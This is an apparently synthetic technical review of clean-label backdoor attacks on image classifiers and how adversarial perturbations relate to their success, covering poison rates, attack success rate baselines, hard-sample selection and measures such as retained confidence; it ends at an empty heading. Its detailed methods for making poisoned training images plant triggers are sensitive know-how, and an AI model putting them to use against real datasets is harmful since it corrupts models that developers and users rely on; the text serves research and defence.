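# Sensitivity to adversarial perturbation and the success of clean-label backdoor attacks

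## Clean-label backdoor attacks and adversarial perturbations

In a clean-label backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to some examples of one class without changing their correct labels. If the attack works, the trained model handles ordinary inputs normally but assigns any input containing the trigger to that class. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return a probability for each class in a fixed list.

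The attack is possible because few developers make all their training data themselves. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, who introduced the method in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), explain that large datasets are expensive, so developers commonly take examples from outside sources, many untrusted, and rely on the model to tolerate a few bad ones. This reliance works for accidental errors but not for deliberate ones.

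CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and ships. Suppose an attacker can get pictures into this collection and wants a classifier trained on it to return "airplane" for any image that contains a certain faint pattern. The pattern is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target class. The attacker adds the trigger to 500 of the airplane photographs, which still show airplanes and keep the label "airplane". The developer unknowingly trains a model, called the victim model, on all 50,000 images. The victim model still returns "frog" for an ordinary photograph of a frog, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. But when the attacker adds the trigger to the frog photograph, the model returns "airplane".

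The attacker therefore has to act both before and after training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The threat model, which defines what the attacker can and cannot do, also lets the attacker alter a limited number of training images but not their labels, and gives the attacker no control over the model's design or training process. Papers on the subject write P(x) for the change that the trigger makes to an input x, so the triggered input is x + P(x). This change can be the same for every image or vary from image to image.

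A clean model, trained on the same task without any poison, serves as the comparison. Attackers and analysts both use surrogate models as stand-ins for the victim model, which an attacker usually cannot inspect.

### Dirty labels and correct labels

The first backdoor attacks were dirty-label attacks. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, in which the attacker stamps a small patch on a few training images and changes their labels to the target class. In the running example, the training set would contain frogs and ships with a patch in the corner and the label "airplane". Nothing else in those images fits the label, so the model learns to associate the patch strongly with "airplane".

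Dirty-label poisons are easy for a person to spot because their labels are visibly wrong, as when a frog is labelled "airplane". To measure how easily such mistakes can be found, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to estimate the probability of each image's given label in a dataset that contained 100 dirty-label poisons. For most of the poisons, that probability was close to zero. The researchers inspected the 300 images with the lowest probabilities by hand and found more than 20 of the poisons, all plainly mislabelled. Finding even a few patched frogs among the airplanes would be reason enough to investigate the whole dataset.

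Correct labels remove that clue. Turner and colleagues accept that an automatic filter may still flag some of the altered airplanes as unusual. But a person who checks a flagged image will see an airplane labelled "airplane". The picture may be slightly poor, but so are many pictures in standard datasets, so the inspector would have to notice the pattern itself. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested whether people could do this, using their own attack on computer-generated images. They briefed 20 people on what triggers look like and showed them sets of five images, one of which carried a trigger. The participants picked the wrong image about 80% of the time, as would be expected from guessing.

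There are also settings in which an attacker has no access to labels at all. NIST gives the example of malware detection: anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus tools decide what label it gets. (The similar-sounding attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) is the reverse case, in which a dishonest labelling contractor falsifies labels and leaves every image untouched.)

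Although clean-label attacks are stealthier than dirty-label ones, NIST says they typically need more poisoned examples, and *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, still describes them as generally weaker. But there are now striking exceptions. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the victim model then assigned about 96% of triggered test images to the target class.

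Defence research has been slow to catch up with clean-label attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that the vast majority tested their defences only against dirty-label attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dated from 2021. Much of the evidence about backdoors therefore comes from small images with wrong labels, and may not apply to clean-label attacks or larger images.

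### Counting the poison

The poison rate, α, is the share of target-class training examples that carry the trigger. Many papers, including the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead define it as the share of the whole training set. That definition makes sense for dirty-label attacks, where the poisons can come from any class, but in a clean-label attack they all come from the target class, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

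In CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set means poisoning 500 images. All 500 are airplanes, and the set has 5,000 airplanes, so α, the poisoned share of the target class, is 10%. In general, if a dataset has C classes of equal size, the poisoned share of the target class is C times the poisoned share of the whole set. The table applies this conversion to some published experiments. Xiang and colleagues reported the share of the target class, and the others reported the share of the whole set.

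| Experiment | Classes | Share of training set | Share of target class (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Xiang and colleagues, small version of CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, 100 classes of ImageNet | 100 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.8% | 80% |

The second and last rows come from *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proves the error bound used in much of the later argument. In the theorem, α is the poisoned share of the target class, while the experiments report the poisoned share of all training images. Putting the experimental 1% into the theorem would therefore understate α by a factor of ten, or a hundred for CIFAR-100.

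By the same conversion, poisoning 0.8% of a dataset with a hundred classes means altering four out of every five images of the target class. A clean-label attack can poison at most the whole target class, which Abad and colleagues point out is only 1% of the data in CIFAR-100. With the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, they could not reach the rates they used for dirty-label attacks even by poisoning every image in the class.

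### Attack success rate and its baseline

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the victim model assigns to the target class. Papers report it with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs the model classifies correctly, because people will notice an attack that greatly lowers that accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the image network ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93% when trained without poison and 91% when trained with it. The poisoned model's ASR was 93%.

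Researchers disagree on which test inputs to count when measuring attack success rate (ASR). Turner and colleagues and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target class is airplane, for example, an airplane classified as an airplane is not a success for the attacker. Abbasi and colleagues instead define ASR over all test inputs, as do Yu and colleagues in their theory.

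The difference matters most when an attack is failing. Suppose the test set has ten equal classes, the target class is airplane, and the tester adds the trigger to every image. A model on which the trigger has no effect still classifies the airplanes, a tenth of the images, as airplanes, so the ASR is near 10%. Yu and colleagues note that around 10% is the lowest ASR to expect in their own results under defences, because 10% of the test images already have the target label. If all the triggered airplanes stay in their class, a reported 20% means that the model classified only about 11% of the other images as airplanes. The correction is small when the ASR is high, with 93% becoming 92%.

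Leaving out the target class does not bring the floor to zero, because a clean model still misclassifies some images as the target class. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would choose the target one time in ten with no trigger present. This is a concern when the training set is small. Xiang and colleagues built small datasets with 100 original images per class and tried, among other attacks, a BadNets patch with the labels left correct. The ASR was 8% and 11% on two ten-class datasets, and 0.5% on a 196-class dataset of car photographs, where random guessing would give 0.51%. These rates are what one would expect if the patch did nothing.

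The trigger may also push inputs towards the target class without any help from poisoned training. Finding out requires adding the trigger to the test images and running them through a model that has not been trained on it. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports such a baseline for a trigger that faintly blends a second image into the first. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 2–3% for the unexposed model and 11–16% after training with ten poisoned images. Because so few poisoned images can raise the ASR, the baseline has to come from a model trained without any. The effect of the poisoning is then the poisoned model's ASR minus that baseline, measured on the same triggered images.

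### Adversarial perturbations

Even without a backdoor, a change that people can hardly see can mislead a classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could switch a network's prediction, although nobody had touched the training data. The altered images became known as adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and add that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that the network classifies correctly, shown with an altered copy that looks the same to people but that the network misclassifies. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this example.

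An adversarial perturbation is the result of a search. The model stays fixed. Its loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, tells the attacker how wrong the model is on a given image, and the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and ε is the perturbation budget. In most of this literature, the budget limits how much each pixel can change. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the range.

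Researchers set the same kind of budget for backdoor triggers, and success rates are hard to interpret without it. Yu and colleagues ran seven earlier clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, first with their original settings and then with every trigger limited to 16/255. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 96% to 23%, and that of a later attack, Narcissus, fell from 92% to 50%. Some of the original settings allow a visible patch or a much stronger pattern at test time, which is a different and easier task.

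The two kinds of attack differ in when the damage happens. NIST classifies adversarial examples as evasion, in which the attacker finds an existing weak spot in a finished model. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning, in which the attacker creates the weak spot by tampering with the training data. In the simplest case, the trigger would have almost no effect on a clean model, so the frog with the faint pattern is classified as an "airplane" only because of those 500 training images.

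In practice, clean-label backdoor attacks and adversarial perturbations overlap. Adversarial perturbations tend to transfer between networks, even those trained on different images, so an attacker can compute them on a surrogate. Turner and colleagues used perturbations computed this way to make the airplanes in the training set harder to recognise before adding the trigger. The trigger itself can also be an adversarial perturbation. It therefore makes sense to ask how badly a given trigger disturbs a clean model, and whether that is related to its success as a backdoor.

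The question became pressing with generative data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with images that a generative model makes from the originals. Developers use it when they have few photographs, and an attacker can hide triggers in the generated images just as in real ones. Xiang and colleagues found that clean-label attacks that work on photographs tend to do worse on generated images. They propose that this is because a clean model, one trained without poisoned data, keeps more of its confidence in the true class when the trigger is added to a generated image. If they are right, measuring the clean model's drop in confidence would help explain why the same attack succeeds on one kind of data and fails on another.

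## Why models ignore triggers on correctly labelled images

Xiang and colleagues base their explanation on an older idea, which Turner and colleagues reached after a plain attack failed. Turner and colleagues took each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as the target and added the BadNets patch only to images that already belonged to it. Although about 75 poisoned images are enough to plant this trigger when the labels are wrong, 1,250 correctly labelled images, a quarter of the class, raised the ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

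### The competition between content and trigger

If a patched image of a frog is labelled "airplane", the patch is the only thing in the image that helps the model predict the label. A patched image of an airplane also shows wings and sky. The model has to learn what airplanes look like to classify the thousands of unpatched ones in the training set, and it can then classify the patched ones correctly too. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignores the patch during training and links it only weakly to the class.

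Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, a revision of the 2018 paper, connect this to how training works. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its loss, and images the model gets wrong have more influence on each adjustment. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label, each image pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p. This value is 0.01 for an airplane the model recognises with 99% confidence and 0.8 for one it recognises with 20% confidence, eighty times as much. If the first airplane carries a trigger, training has almost nothing left to correct, so the link between the trigger and "airplane" barely grows.

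Turner and colleagues found, however, that the model depended entirely on the trigger when all 5,000 images of a class carried it. The model misclassified ordinary images of that class, and overall accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points. In the airplane class, for example, no untriggered images remained in the training set, so the model could use the trigger to classify every training airplane correctly without learning features such as wings and sky.

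### Making the images harder to classify

If models ignore the trigger because the images are easy to classify, an attacker can make the images harder for a model while keeping them recognisable to people. Turner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this before adding the trigger patch.

The first method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of numbers into an image. The researchers found the lists that best reproduced a training image and an image of a different class, then generated a new image from a point between the two lists. Images less than a fifth of the way towards the second list worked no better than the plain patch. At a fifth, the attack success rate rose substantially when they poisoned 6% of the class (300 images), and the images still generally fitted their labels.

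Their second method added an adversarial perturbation computed on a surrogate. This worked better, and larger perturbations worked better still. With 75 poisoned airplane images, the plain patch had an ASR near zero, but the ASR exceeded 70% when the researchers also let each pixel's brightness change by up to 16 or 32 levels. However, the larger perturbation visibly distorted the images, and the smaller occasionally made a label look wrong. For their main experiments, they chose a milder perturbation that left the labels plausible. With it, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes, though 20 images achieved little.

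A higher ASR alone doesn't prove that the model has switched from the image's content to the trigger, so Turner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the training loss. They poisoned 300 automobile images and tracked the model's loss on them throughout training. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. The model was therefore classifying these images mainly by the trigger, and it never properly learned their content.

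Developers often augment training data by flipping and cropping images at random. This makes the task harder because the model must classify the altered versions too, but it can also cut the trigger out of the image. When the trigger survived the flips and crops, augmentation often raised the ASR. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the harder task made the model rely more on the trigger.

### Choosing images that are already hard

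Perturbing an image changes more than its difficulty, so these experiments leave some doubt about what makes the attack work. Later researchers removed much of that doubt by choosing which images to poison and adding only the trigger to them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, point out that early clean-label attacks picked images at random, as if all were equally useful. In a conference presentation, Nguyen and colleagues use stop signs to illustrate how images differ in usefulness. A model can recognise some stop signs without the trigger, but needs it to classify others as "Stop".

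Gao and colleagues, in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023), proposed ranking the target-class images by difficulty with the help of a surrogate model. They used three scores:

- The loss is high when the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability.
- The gradient norm is the size of the adjustment that the image would cause in the surrogate's parameters.
- The number of forgetting events is how often, during training, the surrogate goes from classifying the image correctly to getting it wrong.

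Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared these scores with random selection on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the target class and tested four triggers. The last two slightly reduce the number of colour shades in the image, which is hard for people to see. The table gives the attack success rate for each selection method.

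| Trigger | Random | Loss | Gradient norm | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 37% | 53% | 53% | 72% |
| Second image, faintly blended in | 53% | 59% | 58% | 71% |
| Fewer shades of blue | 1% | 28% | 38% | 74% |
| Fewer shades of all three colours | 1% | 48% | 53% | 78% |

Within each row, only the choice of images changes. Every score beat random selection, and forgetting events did best throughout. For the two subtle colour triggers, changing the images took the attack from failing completely to working about three times in four. Wu and colleagues improved on forgetting events by also considering which wrong classes the surrogate confused each image with. Favouring images with more varied mistakes raised the best result to 82% for the patch and 85% for the blended image.

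These scores require a surrogate trained on every class. Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who has only the target-class images, as when each data supplier provides a single class. One of their solutions uses an existing network, trained on other images, to convert each image into a list of features. An image counts as hard if its features are far, on average, from those of its nearest neighbours in the class. This score correlated moderately (0.50) with a standard measure of difficulty that uses all the classes. Their other solution trains a surrogate to distinguish the target class from unrelated images, then picks the target-class images with the highest loss.

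On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned, the best of these methods raised the ASR of the BadNets patch on a ResNet-18 from 45% to 92%. For a blended image it rose from 38% to 61%, and for a pattern of faint stripes from 61% to 85%. The gains were much smaller on a dataset of traffic signs, which look less like the pictures used to judge difficulty. There the patch went from 6% to 11% at best and the stripes from 48% to 57%, and in some tests selection did worse than chance. *Wicked Oddities* therefore supports the argument more strongly for ordinary photographs than for specialised ones. (In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, researchers apply the same idea to text.)

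Nguyen and colleagues also tested poisoning easy images instead of hard ones. They poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images with Narcissus, whose trigger strengthens features of the target class. The ASR was 56% with randomly chosen images, 90% with hard ones and 13% with easy ones.

This result affects how to measure retained confidence, the clean model's average probability for the target class on triggered target-class images. The three Narcissus attacks use the same trigger on the same class, so averaging over the whole class gives them the same value, even though their success rates range from 13% to 90%. To reflect this difference, the average would have to cover only the images that the attacker poisoned.

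Poisoning hard images helps, but an attack can also succeed with randomly chosen ones. When Wu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues each poisoned 500 random images with the BadNets patch, they reached ASRs of 37% and 45%, respectively, higher than Turner and colleagues achieved for most classes with 1,250. The networks and training procedures differed, so whether a plain trigger fails depends partly on the experimental setup.

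Yang and colleagues provide a far stronger example. They added a trigger to 20 random images from the target class, changed nothing else, and reached an ASR of 96%. A single poisoned image gave 74%. A clean model assigned only 5% of images with this trigger to the target class, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the effect.

Yang and colleagues designed a trigger that stands out from the normal variation in photographs, reasoning that a model would learn it easily. Timing may also matter. At the start of training the model can't yet recognise airplanes, so every image is hard, and the model could learn a sufficiently distinctive trigger before it learns the images' content. Yu and colleagues' attack is consistent with this, as its ASR was already fairly high near the beginning of training. Retained confidence relies on a finished clean model, so it measures only how easy the images are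 at the end of training.

Even so, Yang and colleagues' result does not refute Xiang and colleagues' explanation. The 5% figure shows that the trigger rarely makes a clean model answer "airplane" for other images, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence when the trigger is on an airplane. The trigger might greatly reduce that confidence, and the attack's success would then fit the explanation.

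### Learning the trigger is not enough

To test directly whether their victim models had learned the trigger, Yu and colleagues showed them the trigger with no photograph underneath. In one experiment, they poisoned 10% of the target class, airplanes, in CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The resulting ResNet-18 assigned 92% of the bare triggers to the target class. But when the trigger was on a photograph, the ASR was only 33%, or about 26% excluding test images of airplanes.

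The gap appears at every poison rate that they tried with this faint trigger, and it nearly closes when the budget doubles:

| Perturbation budget | Share of target class poisoned (α) | Trigger alone assigned to target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| 8/255 | 10% | 92% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 98% | 47% |
| 16/255 | 6% | 99% | 86% |
| 16/255 | 10% | 100% | 93% |
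| 16/255 | 20% | 100% | 94% |

VGG16, which has a different design, behaved similarly. The result was 95% for the trigger alone, and the attack success rate was 48% at the lower budget with a 10% poisoning rate.

The trigger-alone test would be stronger evidence if it included a clean model for comparison. A faint trigger without a photograph is an almost black image, and a clean model also has to assign that image to some class, which could happen to be "airplane". This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the percentage rises with the number of poisoned images and was just as high or higher when Yu and colleagues put the trigger on a grey background.

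They explain the gap by saying that the model uses both the photograph and the trigger and follows whichever is stronger. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a frog photograph puts "frog" 6 points ahead of "airplane", and that the model has learned to add 4 points to "airplane" when it detects the trigger. On a blank background, those 4 points are enough for the model to return "airplane". On the frog photograph, "frog" still wins by 2 points. If doubling the trigger's strength raises its contribution to 8 points, the model returns "airplane" for the frog photograph too.

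Yu and colleagues used the larger budget in both training and testing, so their table can't show which of the two mattered. Yang and colleagues separated them by changing the trigger's strength only at test time. They poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images with a very faint trigger, at 4/255, and the victim model's ASR was 37% when tested at the same strength. Raising the strength to 10/255 at test time increased the ASR to 96%. The model had already learned the pattern, but at the fainter strength the rest of the image usually determined its prediction. Turner and colleagues had seen the same effect with their patch. Whenever a faint patch had an ASR above 20%, making it fully visible at test time raised the ASR to nearly 100%.

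A clean-label attack thus has two requirements. The model must learn the trigger from images of the target class, and the trigger must then outweigh the content of images from other classes. The second requirement also helps explain why some of Turner and colleagues' hard images worked better than others. In another experiment, they added random noise to the training images before applying the patch. A little noise raised the ASR, but a lot of noise lowered it sharply, even though very noisy images are the hardest to classify.

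They argue that an airplane buried in noise has few usable features, so even a weak link between the patch and "airplane" is enough to classify it. That weak link cannot outweigh the features in a clear photograph of a frog. They suspect that the GAN pictures had the same problem, because the blending blurred the features of both classes. An adversarial perturbation instead adds features of a wrong class. To classify such an image correctly, the model has to learn to label it "airplane" despite those features, and the attacker needs it to do the same when the patch appears on a frog.

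Retained confidence is relevant only to the first hurdle, because it is measured only on target-class images. It indicates how much a triggered airplane still looks like an airplane to a clean model, and so how much pressure there is to learn the trigger. A trigger that disrupts airplanes may also disrupt frogs, which would help with the second hurdle, but retained confidence doesn't measure that. The error bound of Yu and colleagues has a separate condition for how the trigger behaves when combined with an image. Low retained confidence can also reflect either missing or misleading evidence. Heavy noise and an adversarial perturbation can both bring a clean model's confidence in "airplane" close to zero, but in Turner and colleagues' experiments only the perturbation made a strong backdoor.

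## Measuring how sensitive a model is to a trigger

Xiang and colleagues define retained confidence with this formula:

APS = E[g_c(x + P(x))], for images x of class c

Here g is the clean model, c is the target class, and g_c is the probability that the model gives that class. E is the expected value, the average over all the images the class could contain. In practice an analyst averages over a sample. If the clean model gives four triggered airplane photographs probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for "airplane", the retained confidence is their average, 0.5.

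Xiang and colleagues write this formula with f instead of g, although f is the victim model elsewhere in their paper. Their text makes clear that they mean the clean model, and their appendix equates the result with a term for the clean model in Yu and colleagues' error bound. Using the victim model would reverse the measure, because a successful attack would produce a value near 1 if the victim model has learned to associate the trigger with airplanes.

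A higher adversarial perturbation sensitivity (APS) means that a model is less sensitive to the trigger. At 0.95, the trigger hardly affects the model, and at 0.05, the model has lost almost all its confidence in the true class. Elsewhere in the literature, high sensitivity means that a small change in the input changes the output a lot. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, uses the word for a quantity that grows with the rate at which a model's outputs respond to its inputs. When Xiang and colleagues write that higher APS leads to lower attack success, they mean that attacks succeed less often on models that are less sensitive to the trigger.

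The measurement takes four steps:

1. Train a clean model on the task.
2. Collect target-class images that the model did not see in training.
3. Add the trigger to each of them.
4. Record the model's probability for the target class on each image, and average.

Measuring retained confidence doesn't require training a victim model, so an analyst can do it before any attack. Some attacks strengthen the trigger at test time. Xiang and colleagues, for example, followed common practice and doubled the strength of the Narcissus trigger when they measured its attack success rate. The third step needs the weaker training version, because retained confidence is supposed to explain whether a model learns the trigger during training.

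### Confidence before the trigger

Suppose that a clean model gives ordinary airplane photographs an average probability of 0.95 for "airplane", and that a trigger lowers this to 0.45. The same model finds cats difficult. It gives ordinary cat photographs an average of 0.50 for "cat", and the trigger lowers this to 0.45 as well. Retained confidence is 0.45 for both classes. The fall in confidence is very different:

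E[g_c(x)] − E[g_c(x + P(x))]

This comes to 0.50 for airplanes and 0.05 for cats. The trigger ruined the model's recognition of airplanes but barely affected its recognition of cats, which was already poor.

The confidence that remains after the trigger is added seems better than the fall in confidence for predicting whether an attack will work. An image's influence on training depends on how confident the model already is, so a triggered airplane and a triggered cat that are both at 0.45 push a model about equally toward learning the trigger, even if their confidence fell by different amounts. The error bound also contains the remaining confidence rather than the fall. But the remaining confidence can't show that the trigger made the images hard, and "sensitivity" is a better name for the fall.

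The distinction affects how to read Xiang and colleagues' comparison of photographs with generated images, because they report the model's confidence only after adding the trigger. If a model is more confident on triggered generated images than on triggered photographs, the trigger may be disturbing the generated images less, or the model may recognise them more easily from the start and lose just as much confidence. Measuring confidence on the same images without the trigger would show which explanation is correct.

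The same problem arises in research on adversarial perturbations. Researchers often summarise attacks by plotting a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and taking the area under the curve. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this area depends on the model's accuracy before any attack, so it is not a fair way to compare models with different starting accuracies. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, deals with the problem by studying only images that the model classifies correctly before the perturbation, 3,000 for each model.

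That filter would help less with retained confidence, because a model can correctly classify a cat with confidence 0.50 and an airplane with confidence 0.95, and both would pass. The filter would also remove the hardest images, the ones a clever attacker would choose to poison. It is simpler to keep every image and report the average with and without the trigger.

### Average probability and average loss

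Yu and colleagues had already measured how much triggers disturb a clean model, but with a different quantity, which they call V_adv:

V_adv = E[−log g_y(x + P(x))], for images x of every class

Here y is the correct class of each image, and −log g_y is the usual training loss. V_adv rises as the model becomes more sensitive, while APS falls. The two measures can also rank triggers differently by how disruptive they are.

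One reason is that the loss is logarithmic. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few images that the model gets badly wrong can dominate the average. Suppose a clean model gives two triggered airplanes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for "airplane", and with another trigger gives them 0.50 each. Retained confidence is 0.50 in both cases, but the average loss is 2.31 in the first and 0.69 in the second. If nine of ten airplanes have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has a probability of one in ten billion, the average loss is again 2.31, although retained confidence is now 0.89.

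The average loss sets a lower bound on retained confidence. It can never be lower than −log of the average probability, so retained confidence on the same target-class images is at least e^(−loss). For example, a loss of 0.69 means that retained confidence is at least 0.50. When the loss is high, the bound is close to zero and barely constrains retained confidence, as the ten airplanes show.

Durgule's experiments suggest that average losses can hide differences between models in practice too. He attacked models with different amounts of adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify perturbed images correctly. Their average losses followed a similar course during the attack, even when their final accuracy under attack differed substantially.

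The other reason for disagreement is that V_adv covers every class. In CIFAR-10, nine tenths of the images it averages over don't belong to the target class. Suppose the target class is airplane, and a trigger makes a clean model classify almost every image as an airplane. Real airplanes keep a probability of 0.95 for their correct class, while all other images drop to 0.01 for theirs. V_adv is then about 4.1, well above the 2.3 of a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. Retained confidence is 0.95, which would suggest that the trigger has no effect. Such triggers are plausible, because Narcissus computes its trigger to make a surrogate model more likely to predict the target class. Yu and colleagues' finding that triggers with a high V_adv tend to work therefore supports Xiang and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

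### Measures that leave out the trigger

Most work on adversarial perturbations measures how a model behaves under any small change, or under the worst one. The table lists these measures alongside the three above. In the table, z(x) is the model's raw scores, which its last step turns into probabilities, and ε is the perturbation budget.

| Measure | Formula | What it describes | Value for a sensitive model |
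|---|---|---|---|
| Retained confidence (APS) | average of g_c(x + P(x)) over class c | one trigger, on one model and class | low |
| Fall in confidence | average of g_c(x) − g_c(x + P(x)) over class c | one trigger, on one model and class | high |
| V_adv | average of −log g_y(x + P(x)) over all classes | one trigger, on one model and dataset | high |
| Accuracy under worst-case attack | share of images classified correctly at every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | the model, on one dataset | low |
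| Distance to the decision boundary | smallest ‖x′ − x‖ at which the model is wrong | the model, at one image | low |
| Input-gradient norm | ‖∇g_c(x)‖ | the model, at one image | high |
| Local Lipschitz constant | largest ‖z(x₁) − z(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ within ε of x | the model, around one image | high |

All of these measures depend on the model as well as the data, even those for a single image. Retained confidence depends on the trigger, the model and the images.

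Accuracy under worst-case attack, or robust accuracy, is the standard measure of a model's resistance to adversarial perturbations. Finding the true worst case is computationally intractable, so researchers search for it. The most common search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one small step:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + s · sign(∇L(x_t)))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the loss. The method moves every pixel a distance s in that direction, and Π then brings the image back within the budget. After repeating this step, often 20 times or more, the researcher checks whether the model still classifies the image correctly.

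A search can miss the worst case, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*. AutoAttack, now the usual standard, reduces this risk by combining four different attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to this variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each search has finished. However, according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of defences built on diffusion models, because those defences obscure the gradients that the search needs. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic as another cause of overestimated robustness.

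The software used to run an attack also makes a large difference. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, one of AutoAttack's component attacks scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

Retained confidence avoids this kind of error when the trigger is already given, because the analyst only has to run the model. But when the trigger comes from a search, a faulty search produces a weaker trigger. The retained confidence is then correct for that trigger but misleading about the attack the trigger is named after. Two research groups that measure the same attack with different software may therefore be measuring different triggers.

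If a model's true robust accuracy on airplanes is 80%, meaning that it classifies 80% of them correctly under every perturbation within 16/255, it also classifies at least 80% of them correctly with any trigger that fits this budget. But a model with low robust accuracy may still be accurate under a particular trigger, because robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation for each image.

The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Attacks that search for this change may find a larger one, so they can overestimate the distance. Chiron and colleagues give a formula for a guaranteed minimum distance, M / (√2 · L). The margin M is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class, and L is the global Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the scores can change anywhere. If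 M is 4 and L is 2, no change smaller than about 1.4 units can alter the model's answer.

A global constant has to cover the model's most erratic behaviour on any possible image, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that it usually gives limits too loose to be useful. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one image, but it is also too hard to compute exactly for large networks, so researchers estimate it. The CLEVER method, described in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), computes the gradient norm at many points sampled near the image and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest norm in the neighbourhood. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead calculates guaranteed upper limits. In its experiments on two handwritten-digit classifiers, one trained to be robust, these limits agreed well with the failure rate under PGD.

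A model's high confidence on an ordinary image is weak evidence of how it will respond to small changes in that image. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant there. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, not that they are common. They also note that comparing an image with a single altered copy gives only a lower bound on the local constant. Likewise, a large response to a trigger proves that the model is sensitive near that image, but a small response does not rule out a much larger response to some other change.

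A trigger can have a much smaller effect than the worst perturbation of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For a rough estimate, suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the probability of "airplane" changes at a rate of 0.005 per unit change in each number. Moving every number by 16/255 in whichever direction lowers the probability reduces it by about 0.96, if the rates stay constant. If each number moves up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the probability typically changes by about 0.02. The budget and the gradient norm are the same in both cases.

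In real models, even a random pattern can be disruptive, though much less so than an adversarial perturbation. At a budget of 16/255, Yu and colleagues measured a V_adv of 2.4 for a random pattern and 8.9 for adversarial perturbations. Knowing the budget or the gradient norm is not a substitute for testing the trigger itself.

### Choosing the clean model and the images

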